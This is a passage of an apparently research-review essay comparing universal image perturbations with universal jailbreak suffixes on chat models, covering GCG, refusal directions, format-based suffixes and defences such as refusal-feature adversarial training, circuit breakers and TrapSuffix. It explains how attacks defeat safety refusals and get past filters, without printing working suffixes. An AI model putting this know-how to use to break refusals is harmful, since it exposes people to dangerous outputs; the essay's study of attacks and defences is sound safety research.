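If the image is only noise, an attacker should be able to compute the perturbation from unrelated pictures. Zhang and colleagues did this with three other image collections and tested the results on ImageNet. On VGG-16, perturbations computed from a collection of everyday objects moved an average of 74.7% of the images into the chosen class, and those computed from a collection of places moved 73.4%. Perturbations computed from ImageNet's own training images did only marginally better. Blank white images and random noise worked less well. The search seems to need pictures with the variety of real scenes, but not pictures of the classes it attacks.

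### Where the accounts disagree

The two accounts overlap, because a boundary is by definition where two classes have equal scores, and the scores depend on features. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, connect them directly. They computed the most curved directions separately for each class and found that moving along one of them changed the score for that class in almost the same way for every image. Approximately,

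score for "frog" = G(position along the direction) + H(everything else in the image)

If a perturbation raises the "frog" score by 6 without changing the other classes' scores, the network would label three images as frogs when "frog" trails their leading classes by 2, 4 and 5 points, whatever the images show. In one example, a deer with faint diamond stripes was classified as a frog. The network also relies on the directions of such perturbations to classify ordinary images, so suppressing its response to them reduces accuracy.

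The feature and geometric accounts still predict different things. If a perturbation works because it contains features of a class, a new network should be able to learn about that class from it, and the perturbation should also work on other networks that have learnt the same features. A purely geometric account requires neither, since the shared directions could be peculiar to one network's boundaries.

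Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested both expectations using perturbations with a target class. They repeated the relabelling experiment on ten groups of ImageNet classes. A network trained on images with single-image perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary images, but one trained on images with universal perturbations reached only 23.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was already down to 34.3% with perturbations computed to work on just 16 images at once. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks.

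Universal perturbations contain predictive features, but far fewer than the single-image perturbations on which Ilyas's team based their account. The experiment may somewhat understate the number of these features, because when the same pattern appears in many training images, the new network can learn that pattern rather than anything more general about the class.

Other results from Park and colleagues support the feature account. The universal perturbations, when enlarged for viewing, showed recognisable parts of the target class, such as birds or the heads of cats. When the researchers cut small patches from the perturbations, the most recognisable ones were the most effective. The perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas single-image perturbations fell to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. A real feature should survive such a shift,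 because an object's class doesn't depend on where it appears in the image.

The evidence from transfer between networks is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues computed a "sea lion" perturbation on ResNet-152 that moved 70% of images into the sea lion class on that network. On four other networks, it changed 42% to 55% of the labels but moved at most 1.6% of the images into the sea lion class. The features that lead one network to predict "sea lion" evidently don't have that effect on most other networks, even though the same perturbation still changes many of their labels. Shared curved directions could explain these changes, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did find that different networks have some of these directions in common.

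Reversing a perturbation could further separate the accounts. If a perturbation v works because it lies along a curved direction, −v should work about as well, whereas if v works by adding the features of a frog, −v should make an image less like a frog. Jetley and colleagues found that moving far enough either way along their directions led into the same class. But they chose those directions for their curvature, and a network may respond in much the same way to a feature such as diamond stripes when light and dark are swapped. The test would be more informative on the recognisable perturbations that Park's team produced.

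More recent work suggests why a network's features might be fragile. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If the directions for ten classes were spread evenly around a circle, neighbouring directions would be 36 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.81. Pushing an activation in the "car" direction would then also move it about 80% as far in the direction of a neighbouring class, such as "truck". *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested this in vision transformers, image networks built on attention, by forcing the class information through a narrow layer. The overlap between classes strongly predicted the structure of the attacks when that layer had two dimensions, but the prediction was weaker with ten dimensions, where the classes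 overlapped less.

This places part of the cause in how the network stores features, whereas Ilyas's team had emphasised the data. The experiment did not study universal perturbations, but if overlap also explains universality, the dominant labels should belong to classes whose directions overlap with those of many others.

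## How far does the comparison with images hold?

Universal attacks on text are older than chat models that refuse requests. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) adapted the universal perturbation from images to language by searching for triggers, short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they accompany. They found triggers for three kinds of model, none of them trained to refuse requests: text classifiers, question-answering models and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that continues a text.

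### Universality without a safety objective

One task was to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the researchers put the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one model's accuracy on pairs where that sentence had originally followed from the first fell from 89.49% to 0.03%. A change in meaning might explain the effect of "nobody", but not that of "tv", which contradicts nothing and still cut another model's accuracy on such pairs to 1.45%.

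Wallace and colleagues trace the effect to the training data. They measured how strongly each word goes with each label:

association = log [p(word, label) ÷ (p(word) × p(label))]

The association between a word and a label is zero if they are unrelated. If a third of all sentence pairs are contradictions, but 90% of the pairs containing a certain word are, that word's association with contradiction is log (0.9 ÷ 0.33), or about 1. "Nobody" had the strongest association with contradiction, and words picked only for their strong association also worked as triggers. The models had learnt to treat such words as signs of a contradiction in any sentence, so one word could mislead them about nearly every pair.

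Triggers mostly failed to push answers the other way, towards "follows". The researchers suspect that the models judge whether one sentence follows from another by the words they share, and a fixed word can't increase that overlap for every pair. If they are right, a fixed string can be universal only where the decision depends on a cue that the string can supply by itself.

"Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" reports a six-token trigger that led GPT-2 to produce racist text even when the user's text had nothing to do with race. Of 100 samples, 63% were explicitly racist, compared with 2% when the prompt was a single word from the trigger. Leaving users' text out of the search gave similar results. This goes further than finding a GCG suffix using a single request, because the search had no user text to fit.

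Competing objectives can't explain these triggers, since the models had no safety objective. Universality therefore doesn't require a conflict between helpfulness and safety. The GPT-2 trigger only had to make one kind of continuation more likely than others, whereas a suffix for a chat model has to overcome a refusal that developers deliberately trained. The conflict may explain why that refusal can fail at all. It may not explain why the same string works on so many requests, and the earlier triggers are a reason to look for a cue that those requests share.

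### The two cases point by point

| | Image classifier | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Every pixel, but only slightly | Typically 20 added tokens, with no limit on which |
| What counts as success | Any change of label, among 1,000 classes | One outcome, a harmful answer to the request |
| What different inputs share | Similar boundaries, or common directions of curvature | One refusal direction, or a few |
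| Where the outputs gather | Dominant labels that the search did not target | An affirmative opening that the search did target |
| What must survive of the input | Nothing | The topic and details of the request |

The image result is surprising in large part because the size limit keeps the change invisible. Zou and colleagues note that text has no real counterpart to this, because people nearly always notice a replaced word. They add that this matters less for refusals than for classifiers, because extra words can change a document's correct label but should never make a chat model give a harmful answer.

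Text classifiers do have a closer counterpart to the image perturbation. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes work by Gao and Oates, who found a single small vector that causes misclassification when an attacker adds it to the vector for every token in a text. A suffix leaves the request's tokens alone and adds new ones, so theories about boundaries very close to an input don't apply to it directly. They could still apply to the activations just before the answer:

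image: x becomes x + v

chat model: a(r) becomes a(r) + d(r, s)

A universal image perturbation adds the same v to every image. A suffix s shifts the activation a(r) for request r by d(r, s), and this shift can differ between requests, as Ball and colleagues' data suggest. A suffix is therefore universal only if its shifts have enough in common.

Universality is less surprising for suffixes than for images because fewer outcomes are possible. Images lie near boundaries between many different pairs of classes, whereas harmful requests all start on the refusing side of one decision. Because they start on the same side, the 50% ceiling on fooling a two-class classifier doesn't apply to suffixes. The evidence for a shared refusal mechanism explains much of why a model would treat refusals on so many subjects as one decision.

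The two cases are most alike in having shared directions, but researchers established these differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues worked from a separate direction for each image, while Arditi and colleagues averaged over requests. To match the image work more closely, researchers could compute the smallest activation change that turns refusal into compliance for each request, then measure how many dimensions those changes span.

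The weakness of image classifiers seems less concentrated in a single direction than that of language models. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five universal perturbations for the same network, no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1, so they lay almost at right angles and no single direction could account for all five. Different suffixes also look nothing alike as text, but they can still move a language model's activation in the same direction.

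The curvature explanation of image perturbations doesn't seem to apply to suffixes. It implies that a shift either way along a curved direction should change the model's decision, but removing the refusal direction makes a model refuse less and adding it makes the model refuse more, as one would expect if the boundary between refusing and complying were fairly flat. A suffix may also change the activation in other directions, though, and the boundary could still be curved along those.

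The dominant labels produced by universal image perturbations resemble the affirmative openings produced by adversarial suffixes, in that very different inputs lead to the same few outputs. This resemblance is partly a result of how researchers designed the suffix search, because GCG's loss specifies the opening, whereas the dominant labels came from the network. A targeted perturbation, such as one designed to make a classifier label every image a sea lion, is a better match.

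### Overriding the input or leaving it readable

The most important difference is that the original input must still shape the output when a suffix attacks a chat model. When Zhang and colleagues added their "sea lion" perturbation to an image, the image influenced the classifier's scores about as little as noise would. This doesn't matter to an attacker who wants only the label "sea lion". A suffix with the same control over a chat model would fail, because the model would write the same text whether the user had asked about explosives, fraud or defamation, and a judge would count at most one success.

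Roughly, the outputs depend on the inputs like this:

image perturbation: label = g(v)

adversarial suffix: refuse or comply = g(s), content of the answer = h(r)

A universal suffix has to make the model comply regardless of the request, but the model's answer must still depend on what was requested. A universal image perturbation doesn't have this constraint, because it can work by making the model's whole output independent of the image.

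The 2019 triggers are closer to the image case. For question answering, Wallace and colleagues put the answer they wanted inside the trigger and added the trigger to the passage the model had to search. The model often picked that answer. The trigger still succeeded 41% to 49% of the time after they replaced the answer inside it with a different one. When they cut every question down to its question word, such as "who?" or "when?", success rose to between 96% and 100%, so the model used almost nothing from the question except its type.

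The attack on GPT-2 is an intermediate case. The researchers aimed for similar content after every input rather than identical text, because a good language model continues a user's words grammatically and so can't produce the same sentence each time. The trigger therefore set the theme, and the user's words could affect only the details. In a jailbreak, the request sets the theme instead, and the suffix mainly affects whether the model will write about it.

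The explanations for universal image perturbations therefore suggest how one change can determine a model's decision on many inputs, but not why the model still answers the specific request in each prompt. Part of the reason must be that a suffix, unlike an image perturbation, leaves the original input unchanged, so the model can still use the request when it generates the answer.

### Do suffixes contain features that dominate the answer?

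In *Adversarial Suffixes May Be Features Too!*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) apply the feature account of image perturbations to suffixes. They noticed that GCG suffixes occasionally make a model answer in numbered points, which suggested that a suffix may contain meaningful features, even if people see only gibberish, and that these features can dominate the model's behaviour. They published an expanded version, *Unleashing the Unseen*, in 2026.

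Their main measurement resembles the one Zhang and colleagues made on images. It correlates the model's last activation for the request and suffix together with its last activation for each one alone. A correlation of 1 means two activations have the same pattern, and 0 means their patterns are unrelated.

| Suffix | Correlation with the request alone | Correlation with the suffix alone |
|---|---|---|
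| Twenty exclamation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| GCG suffixes, each made for one request | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Makes the model answer in verse | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Makes the model answer in numbered points | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Makes the model answer as a computer program | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Makes the model repeat itself | 0.30 | 0.89 |

The last four are vectors rather than strings. The researchers fed them straight into the model and did not require them to correspond to any text, so a user could not type them.

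These results differ in one respect from those for images, where a perturbation made for a single image had little influence of its own. On this measure, a GCG suffix made for a single request already has more influence than the request itself. This fits the finding that many single-request suffixes also work on other requests, and the evidence that suffixes hijack attention.

But the correlation does not reliably show what most influences the answer. A harmful request alone produces an activation that leads to refusal. Any attack that makes the model comply must change that activation, so the correlation with the original activation will tend to fall whether the attack adds a feature, weakens the refusal signal or does something else. Researchers could separate these possibilities by comparing suffixes that succeed with others that change the activation just as much but fail.

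The measure also covers only the start of the answer. Zhao and colleagues use the last activation because, they say, it contains everything needed to generate the response, but later tokens of the answer can also draw on the request. In one of their examples, a suffix that produces computer programs dominates the activation, whose correlation with the request is only 0.17. Yet when the user asks for three tips for staying healthy, the model still gives health tips, formatted as a BASIC program.

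### Suffixes derived from harmless answers

The more striking evidence comes from suffixes that the researchers derived without any harmful material. They prepared 1,000 harmless requests with answers in verse, and the same number with answers in numbered points. From each set they derived suffixes that reproduce the format, and then tried these suffixes on 500 other harmless requests and on 520 harmful ones from AdvBench. *Unleashing the Unseen* gives these results, as judged by GPT-4:

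| Suffix | Llama-2 7B, harmless answers in the format | Llama-2 7B, attack success | Mistral 7B, harmless answers in the format | Mistral 7B, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse, as text | 88.4% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Numbered points, as text | 87.0% | 67.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Verse, as vectors | 96.4% | 3.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% |
| Numbered points, as vectors | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

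Llama-2 answered none of the harmful requests without a suffix, but it answered two thirds of them when given a suffix meant only to produce numbered points. This is good evidence that a suffix can defeat refusals through something useful in ordinary answers. Mistral's results are weaker evidence about the suffixes because it has weaker safety training and may have answered some of the requests without one.

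The verse suffix is the main counterexample. It controlled the form of Llama-2's harmless answers about as reliably as the other suffix did, but it got the model to comply with almost no harmful requests. A feature can evidently dominate the style of an answer without affecting refusal.

The agreeable-opening account could explain the difference. A refusal can be in verse, but an answer in numbered points has to begin with something like "1. The first step", so a suffix that imposes numbered points also rules out the stock openings of Llama-2's refusals. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it with a format that has a fixed opening and no connection to giving instructions.

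Zhao and colleagues derived other suffixes from harmful answers and tested them on harmless requests for visible effects on style. One that tended to produce stories did so on only 28.6% of the harmless requests, yet it defeated refusals on 93.5% of the harmful ones. So a suffix can defeat refusals with little visible effect on style, and the verse example shows that a visible style is not enough on its own.

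The researchers acknowledge that some of their suffixes produced no style they could see, and suggest that these either contain no feature or contain one that people fail to recognise. Research on images shows that such hidden features are possible. But if an unseen feature can explain any suffix that works, no result could count against the feature account. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by testing whether new networks could learn from the perturbations.

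The nearest thing to that experiment here is a set of fine-tuning tests. The researchers trained models on harmless answers in various formats, after which no suffix was needed:

| Training answers | Llama-2 7B, attack success | GPT-4o, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Random harmless answers | 20.2% | 0.5% |
| Answers in verse | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Answers in numbered points | 80.4% | 72.7% |

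Numbered points again did far more damage than verse, which supports the view that the format itself weakens refusals, rather than the oddness of a string. But the feature in these tests is in the answers a model learns to write, whereas in the image experiment it was in the perturbation. The tests therefore don't show that the tokens of an ordinary GCG suffix contain such features.

The evidence on that point is more limited for text than for vectors. The team's best text suffix from harmful answers worked on 77.8% of the harmful requests put to Llama-2, almost the same as the 76.7% for the best of 1,000 GCG suffixes. A text suffix with the same success rate also produced numbered points on 78.6% of the harmless requests. The researchers suspect that their method converges on this format because many harmful requests call for step-by-step instructions. GCG's search could favor it for the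 same reason, which would be consistent with the numbered answers that GCG suffixes occasionally produce.

### Readable fragments

Some GCG suffixes contain readable fragments, such as a near-instruction to begin with "Sure". Zou and colleagues contrast these with image perturbations, which they describe as typically having no meaningful features. Park and colleagues later found recognisable birds and cats' heads in universal image perturbations, which weakens the contrast.

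Readable fragments could explain part of a suffix's effect without the feature account. The model may follow them as instructions, in which case the suffix would be universal for the same reason a handwritten jailbreak is. But the unreadable tokens must also contribute something, because a plain instruction to begin with "Sure" worked much less often than the suffixes did. Other successful suffixes contain no evident instruction.

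In 2019, Wallace and colleagues tested what fragments do by removing tokens one at a time from their question-answering triggers. Every removal made the trigger less effective on the model used in the search, even when the token was only punctuation. When they shuffled the tokens, most new orders worked poorly, but the best came close to the original. The triggers therefore depended on token order, but more than one order could work, which would be unusual for a sentence. Some tokens did make sense. For example, triggers for "why" questions included "because", which often comes just before the answer in ordinary passages.

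Similar removal tests on GCG suffixes would show whether the readable fragments account for most of the effect. The answer could differ between suffixes, since the search selects strings only for producing an affirmative opening, regardless of whether they act as an instruction, act as a feature, or draw attention away from the request.

### What carries over from images

The best-supported parallel is that one fixed change can control a decision across many inputs if the decision depends on something those inputs share. Wallace and colleagues found a shared cue of this kind in the training data of text classifiers, and intervening on the refusal direction has large effects in chat models. This parallel doesn't depend on safety training, and it would hold even if the theories of image perturbations were wrong.

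The feature account of adversarial images applies in part to suffixes. Features of ordinary answers can defeat refusals, at least when researchers build suffixes around them and the format leaves little room for a refusal. It is still uncertain whether typical GCG suffixes work this way. There is stronger evidence that suffixes dominate the model's activations, mainly from experiments that blocked or weakened the suffixes' influence on the chat-template tokens. These experiments provide causal evidence, which the correlations do not.

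The comparison with images is only a loose analogy for curved boundaries and dominant labels. No evidence discussed here connects curvature to refusals, and jailbroken responses share a common opening, much like a dominant label, because GCG's loss targets that opening. The idea that the input becomes noise is misleading for suffixes, because the model couldn't answer a harmful request that had been reduced to noise.

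## What happens to universality when models are trained against the shared weakness?

Defences can help test explanations of universality. If refusals of different requests depend on a common mechanism, training that strengthens that mechanism should protect a model even against suffixes and requests not used in training. If a suffix instead creates a separate conflict for each request, the protection should be strongest for the training requests and others like them.

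### Training without the refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, first checked whether attacks work by lowering the signal along the refusal direction. They took successful prompts from GCG and three readable attacks on three open models, then reran them with the signal reset to its average level for plain harmful requests. Most of the attacks stopped working. Adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse anything, but this reset only undid what the attacks had changed.

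They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. During part of the training on harmful requests, they removed the refusal direction, so the models had to learn to refuse without it. They recomputed the direction every four steps because training shifts it. The training included no adversarial suffixes, and afterwards the models ran normally.

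A control group of models received the same training without the removal. The table shows how often GCG succeeded on 400 requests, averaged over three automatic judges. It also shows how many requests the models answered out of 100 from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | GCG, original model | GCG, ordinary refusal training | GCG, training with removal | Harmless requests answered, original model | Harmless requests answered, training with removal |
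|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% | 92.4% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 61.4% | 54.7% | 11.6% | 89.2% | 88.7% |

Ordinary refusal training on the same requests hardly helped, so the protection must come from learning to refuse without the usual signal. The trained Llama model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests even without an attack, so suffixes added only about 6 percentage points to its rate of harmful answers, compared with about 17 before the training.

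Another defence in the comparison trained models on strings that GCG had found. After this training, GCG still succeeded 22.5% of the time on Llama and 22.7% on Mistral. Removing the direction therefore protected these models better than training on actual suffixes did, as we would expect if suffixes are more alike inside the model than as text.

This is only moderate evidence against separate conflicts, because the training requests covered many subjects and may have strengthened each refusal separately. A stricter test would train a model only on requests about fraud, for example, and then try suffixes on requests about explosives. There is also some doubt about the figures, because Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, could not reliably reproduce the method's results and left it out of their comparison.

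Some GCG suffixes still worked on the trained Llama model by making it answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that the instructions they used to compute the direction were not varied enough to cover such language. This fits the finding that refusal directions for some languages differ substantially from the English one.

### Two routes to a harmful answer

A suffix might lower the refusal signal, or it might force an agreeable opening in some other way. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models against both by removing the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens and by training the models to recover from harmful openings.

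The researchers also tested each half of the training separately on Llama 3 8B. The last two columns show how often the model gave harmful answers when the researchers supplied a harmful opening or removed the refusal direction themselves.

| Training | GCG | Harmful opening supplied | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.0% | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary refusals | 62.0% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
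| Refusals after harmful openings | 50.0% | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Refusals without the refusal direction | 50.0% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Each half alone protected the model almost completely against the intervention it targeted, but GCG still worked on half the requests. If the two halves had acted independently, combining them would have left a GCG success rate of 62% × (50 ÷ 62)² ≈ 40%, but the actual rate was 2%. One explanation is that a suffix can work in either of two ways, so when training blocks one, the search finds a suffix that uses the other.

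The GCG rates come from only 100 requests, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. Across three random seeds, GCG succeeded an average of 3% of the time after the combined training and 50% of the time after training on harmful openings alone.

One variant doesn't fit this explanation. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction during training, as Yu's team had done, the model still gave harmful answers about 76% of the time after either direct intervention, but GCG succeeded only 14% of the time. A model can therefore have both weaknesses even if GCG can't reliably exploit them.

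The combined training also reduced GCG's success rate on three other models, from 34% to 6% on Llama 2 7B, from 82% to 8% on Mistral 7B and from 46% to 0% on Gemma 7B. Some of the protection extended to other languages without extra training data. When the researchers translated harmful requests into Tamil, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers fell from 20.2% to 0.5%. Those prompts had no suffix, but the drop shows that the training affected inputs quite unlike those it used.

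The final Llama 3 model refused about 29% of 200 harmless prompts chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals, compared with 20% for the version trained only on harmful openings. When the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token during training, the model refused 49.5%. The researchers give no figure for the original model, so we can't tell how much of the 29% the training caused.

### Spreading refusal over several directions

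Models have several refusal directions, but these do not necessarily back one another up. When Coalson and Hong removed a single direction from each of four models, the models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 92% of requests. The researchers therefore tried to train models to refuse in several independent ways.

The training has ten rounds. In each round, the researchers find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing, and add it to a list. They then train the model to refuse while they remove every direction on the list. If q_1 to q_k are directions of length 1 at right angles that together cover the list, each activation x becomes

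x′ = x − (q_1 · x) q_1 − … − (q_k · x) q_k

The model can't fall back on a refusal direction from an earlier round, so it has to develop another. The researchers then ran new GCG searches against every trained model:

| Model | GCG, before | GCG, after | Harmless requests answered, before | Harmless requests answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0% | 1.5% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.5% | 1.0% | 98% | 92% |
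| Gemma 2 2B | 59.5% | 3.0% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.0% | 1.0% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 46.0% | 2.0% | 94% | 96% |

The test used 50 harmless requests from XSTest, so the drop on Llama 3 amounts to three requests. The losses on Llama 2 and Gemma 2 9B are much too large to dismiss as a difference of a few requests.

The training made refusal less dependent on any one direction. When the researchers removed all ten listed directions from the trained Llama 3, its rate of harmful answers rose only from 0% to 1%. The rate rose to 97% for a version trained with only the newest direction removed in each round. GCG lowered the signal along the five most active directions by just 10% to 15%. But the model still had a partial weak point, because removing a single direction found in a new search led it to give harmful answers to 17% of requests.

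The trained Llama 3 model also helps separate two explanations of how suffixes work. It complied with 83.5% to 87.5% of requests when the researchers supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of GCG's target opening. If suffixes could still produce that opening, they should have succeeded often. With the earlier formula, and assuming that the model behaves similarly after an opening that a suffix has produced,

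p(opening) ≈ 0.01 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.2%

The training must therefore have protected this model mainly by preventing suffixes from producing the opening. This supports the view that the shared weakness lies in what happens before the first word of the answer. It may also explain why GCG still had a 50% success rate in Xie's experiment, which protected a single direction, since the suffixes may have used other directions to force the opening. That explanation is a conjecture because the two experiments used different training data and judges.

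Developers may also be able to spread out refusal by changing the refusals they use in training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that varying how refusals open can spread refusal over more directions and weaken attacks that remove one. This supports the idea that stock phrases encourage a common refusal mechanism. Training on longer refusals can spread the refusal signal over more of the answer. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), removing the refusal direction after such training lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models. These results come from attacks that edit the model, and suffixes may behave differently.

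### Defences that work differently

A defence can stop suffixes without strengthening refusal. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced training that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful output, so the model tends to produce nonsense instead of a harmful answer. In Xie's tests of models with this training, GCG never succeeded on Llama 3, Mistral or Gemma, but it worked 24% of the time on Llama 2. Researchers have since got past circuit breakers by disguising requests as computer code and by editing the model's activations.

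Latent adversarial training changes a model's activations in whatever way most encourages a harmful answer, again without singling out the refusal direction, and teaches the model to resist. In Coalson and Hong's comparison, it reduced GCG's success rate to between 0% and 4.5% on the same five models. The average success rate across six kinds of attack was 2.1%, compared with 1.6% for their own method, a difference that was not statistically significant. But latent adversarial training caused more unnecessary refusals, and the Llama 2 model trained this way answered only 10% of the harmless XSTest requests.

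A low GCG success rate after training is therefore not enough to identify the cause of universality. Comparisons within a single method are more informative, such as Yu's between models trained on the same requests with and without the refusal direction removed.

The success rates also don't measure universality directly. Yu's team used HarmBench's standard GCG attack, as did Coalson and Hong, and that attack searches for a separate suffix for each request. A universal suffix may still exist even if those searches fail, as Zou and colleagues' results on Llama-2 showed. A direct test would take suffixes that make the model comply with many harmful requests before the training, count how many requests they still work on afterwards, and then run a new joint search on the trained model.

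### Setting traps for the search

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, focused on the search itself. They chose rare tokens as traps and fine-tuned models so that GCG and similar methods would be drawn to those tokens without finding a jailbreak. During training they compared a random string s with a copy s′ that contained trap tokens. One part of the training loss was

penalty = max(0, L(r, s′) − L(r, s) + 0.42)

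where L is the loss that an attacker tries to lower. If the random string has a loss of 2.5, the penalty disappears once the copy's loss is 2.08 or less, so the copy looks better to the search. A second part of the training loss pushes the copy's loss back up, to stop it from becoming a working suffix. The other parts make the gradient point towards trap tokens and teach the model to give a harmless answer without a refusal when it encounters them. Searches that stop as soon as the refusal disappears then end too early.

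Du and colleagues tried five attacks on three models, with 100 requests each, and report that average success fell from 53% to 1%. (The abstract gives "below 0.01%", but the results table lists 0.01 as a proportion, which is 1%.) The 1% figure excludes jailbreaks whose suffixes contained trap tokens, because a developer could trace them. The researchers counted 124 jailbreaks, 109 of them traceable. If that count covers all 1,500 attempts, the models gave harmful answers in about 8% of them.

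Of the 124 jailbreaks, 91 came from an attack that searched using 50 requests, a method that favours universal suffixes. All 91 were traceable, so the headline figure excludes them. The defence may therefore have been much better at marking shared suffixes than at stopping them.

These results explain little about why a suffix works on many requests, because the method makes effective strings harder to find without targeting the mechanism they exploit. But suffixes found on the original models also stopped working on the trained ones, so the training did more than mislead new searches. The same amount of ordinary fine-tuning might also have broken those suffixes, but the researchers don't report that comparison. They also took their training and test requests from the same benchmark of 100 and mention no held-out requests, so the experiment can't show whether the protection extends to new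 requests.

The evidence that attackers can't adapt to the defence is limited. When an attacker knew all the trap tokens and avoided them, GCG succeeded on none of 25 requests to Qwen 2.5 7B, but it had succeeded on only 4 of 25 without the defence. With a sample that small, the true success rate against the defence could still be as high as about 11%. The training also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The main evaluation doesn't test whether the trained models refuse harmless requests.

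### Newer models and the filters around them

Du's team also tried suffixes from the three original open models on commercial models, using an attack designed for transfer. The success rates depended heavily on the model used in the search:

| Target | Suffixes from Qwen 2.5 7B | Suffixes from Llama 3 8B | Suffixes from Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4% | 11% | 3% |
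| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 1% |

Suffixes could thus still transfer to some models that companies offered in 2025, though usually at low rates. All three models are now well behind the companies' latest. Like other failed transfers, the low rates don't show whether these models have universal suffixes of their own.

Results from a commercial service can also reflect filters around the model. Du and colleagues show how large this effect can be by adding filters to unmodified open models. A filter that blocks improbable text reduced GCG's success on Vicuna from 71% to 9%, but AutoDAN's readable prompts worked 49% of the time with or without it. WildGuard, a separate model that checks the prompt first, reduced GCG's success to zero on all three models. The suffixes would still have defeated the models' own refusals if they had got past the filter.

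Some defences combine features of a filter and a change to the model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a detector that reads the model's activations and triggers a stronger refusal signal when it detects harm. This defence reduced the success rate of prefix injection from 98.2% to 3.3%. A detector and refusal direction fitted on AdvBench also helped on HarmBench, so the signals they use are not specific to one set of requests. The detector raised no false alarms on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but MMLU questions rarely sound harmful, so this is weak evidence about how often it would wrongly flag borderline requests.

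The four teams discussed here that tested suffix defences, led by Yu, Xie, Coalson and Du, did not test them on reasoning models. Coalson and Hong warn that training a model to reason may produce refusal mechanisms that do not correspond to simple directions. Attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer work on gpt-oss, which reasons before it answers, but a suffix would have to make the model write that opening itself, despite the reasoning that comes first. We can't infer from the results on ordinary chat models how often one string could do that across many requests.
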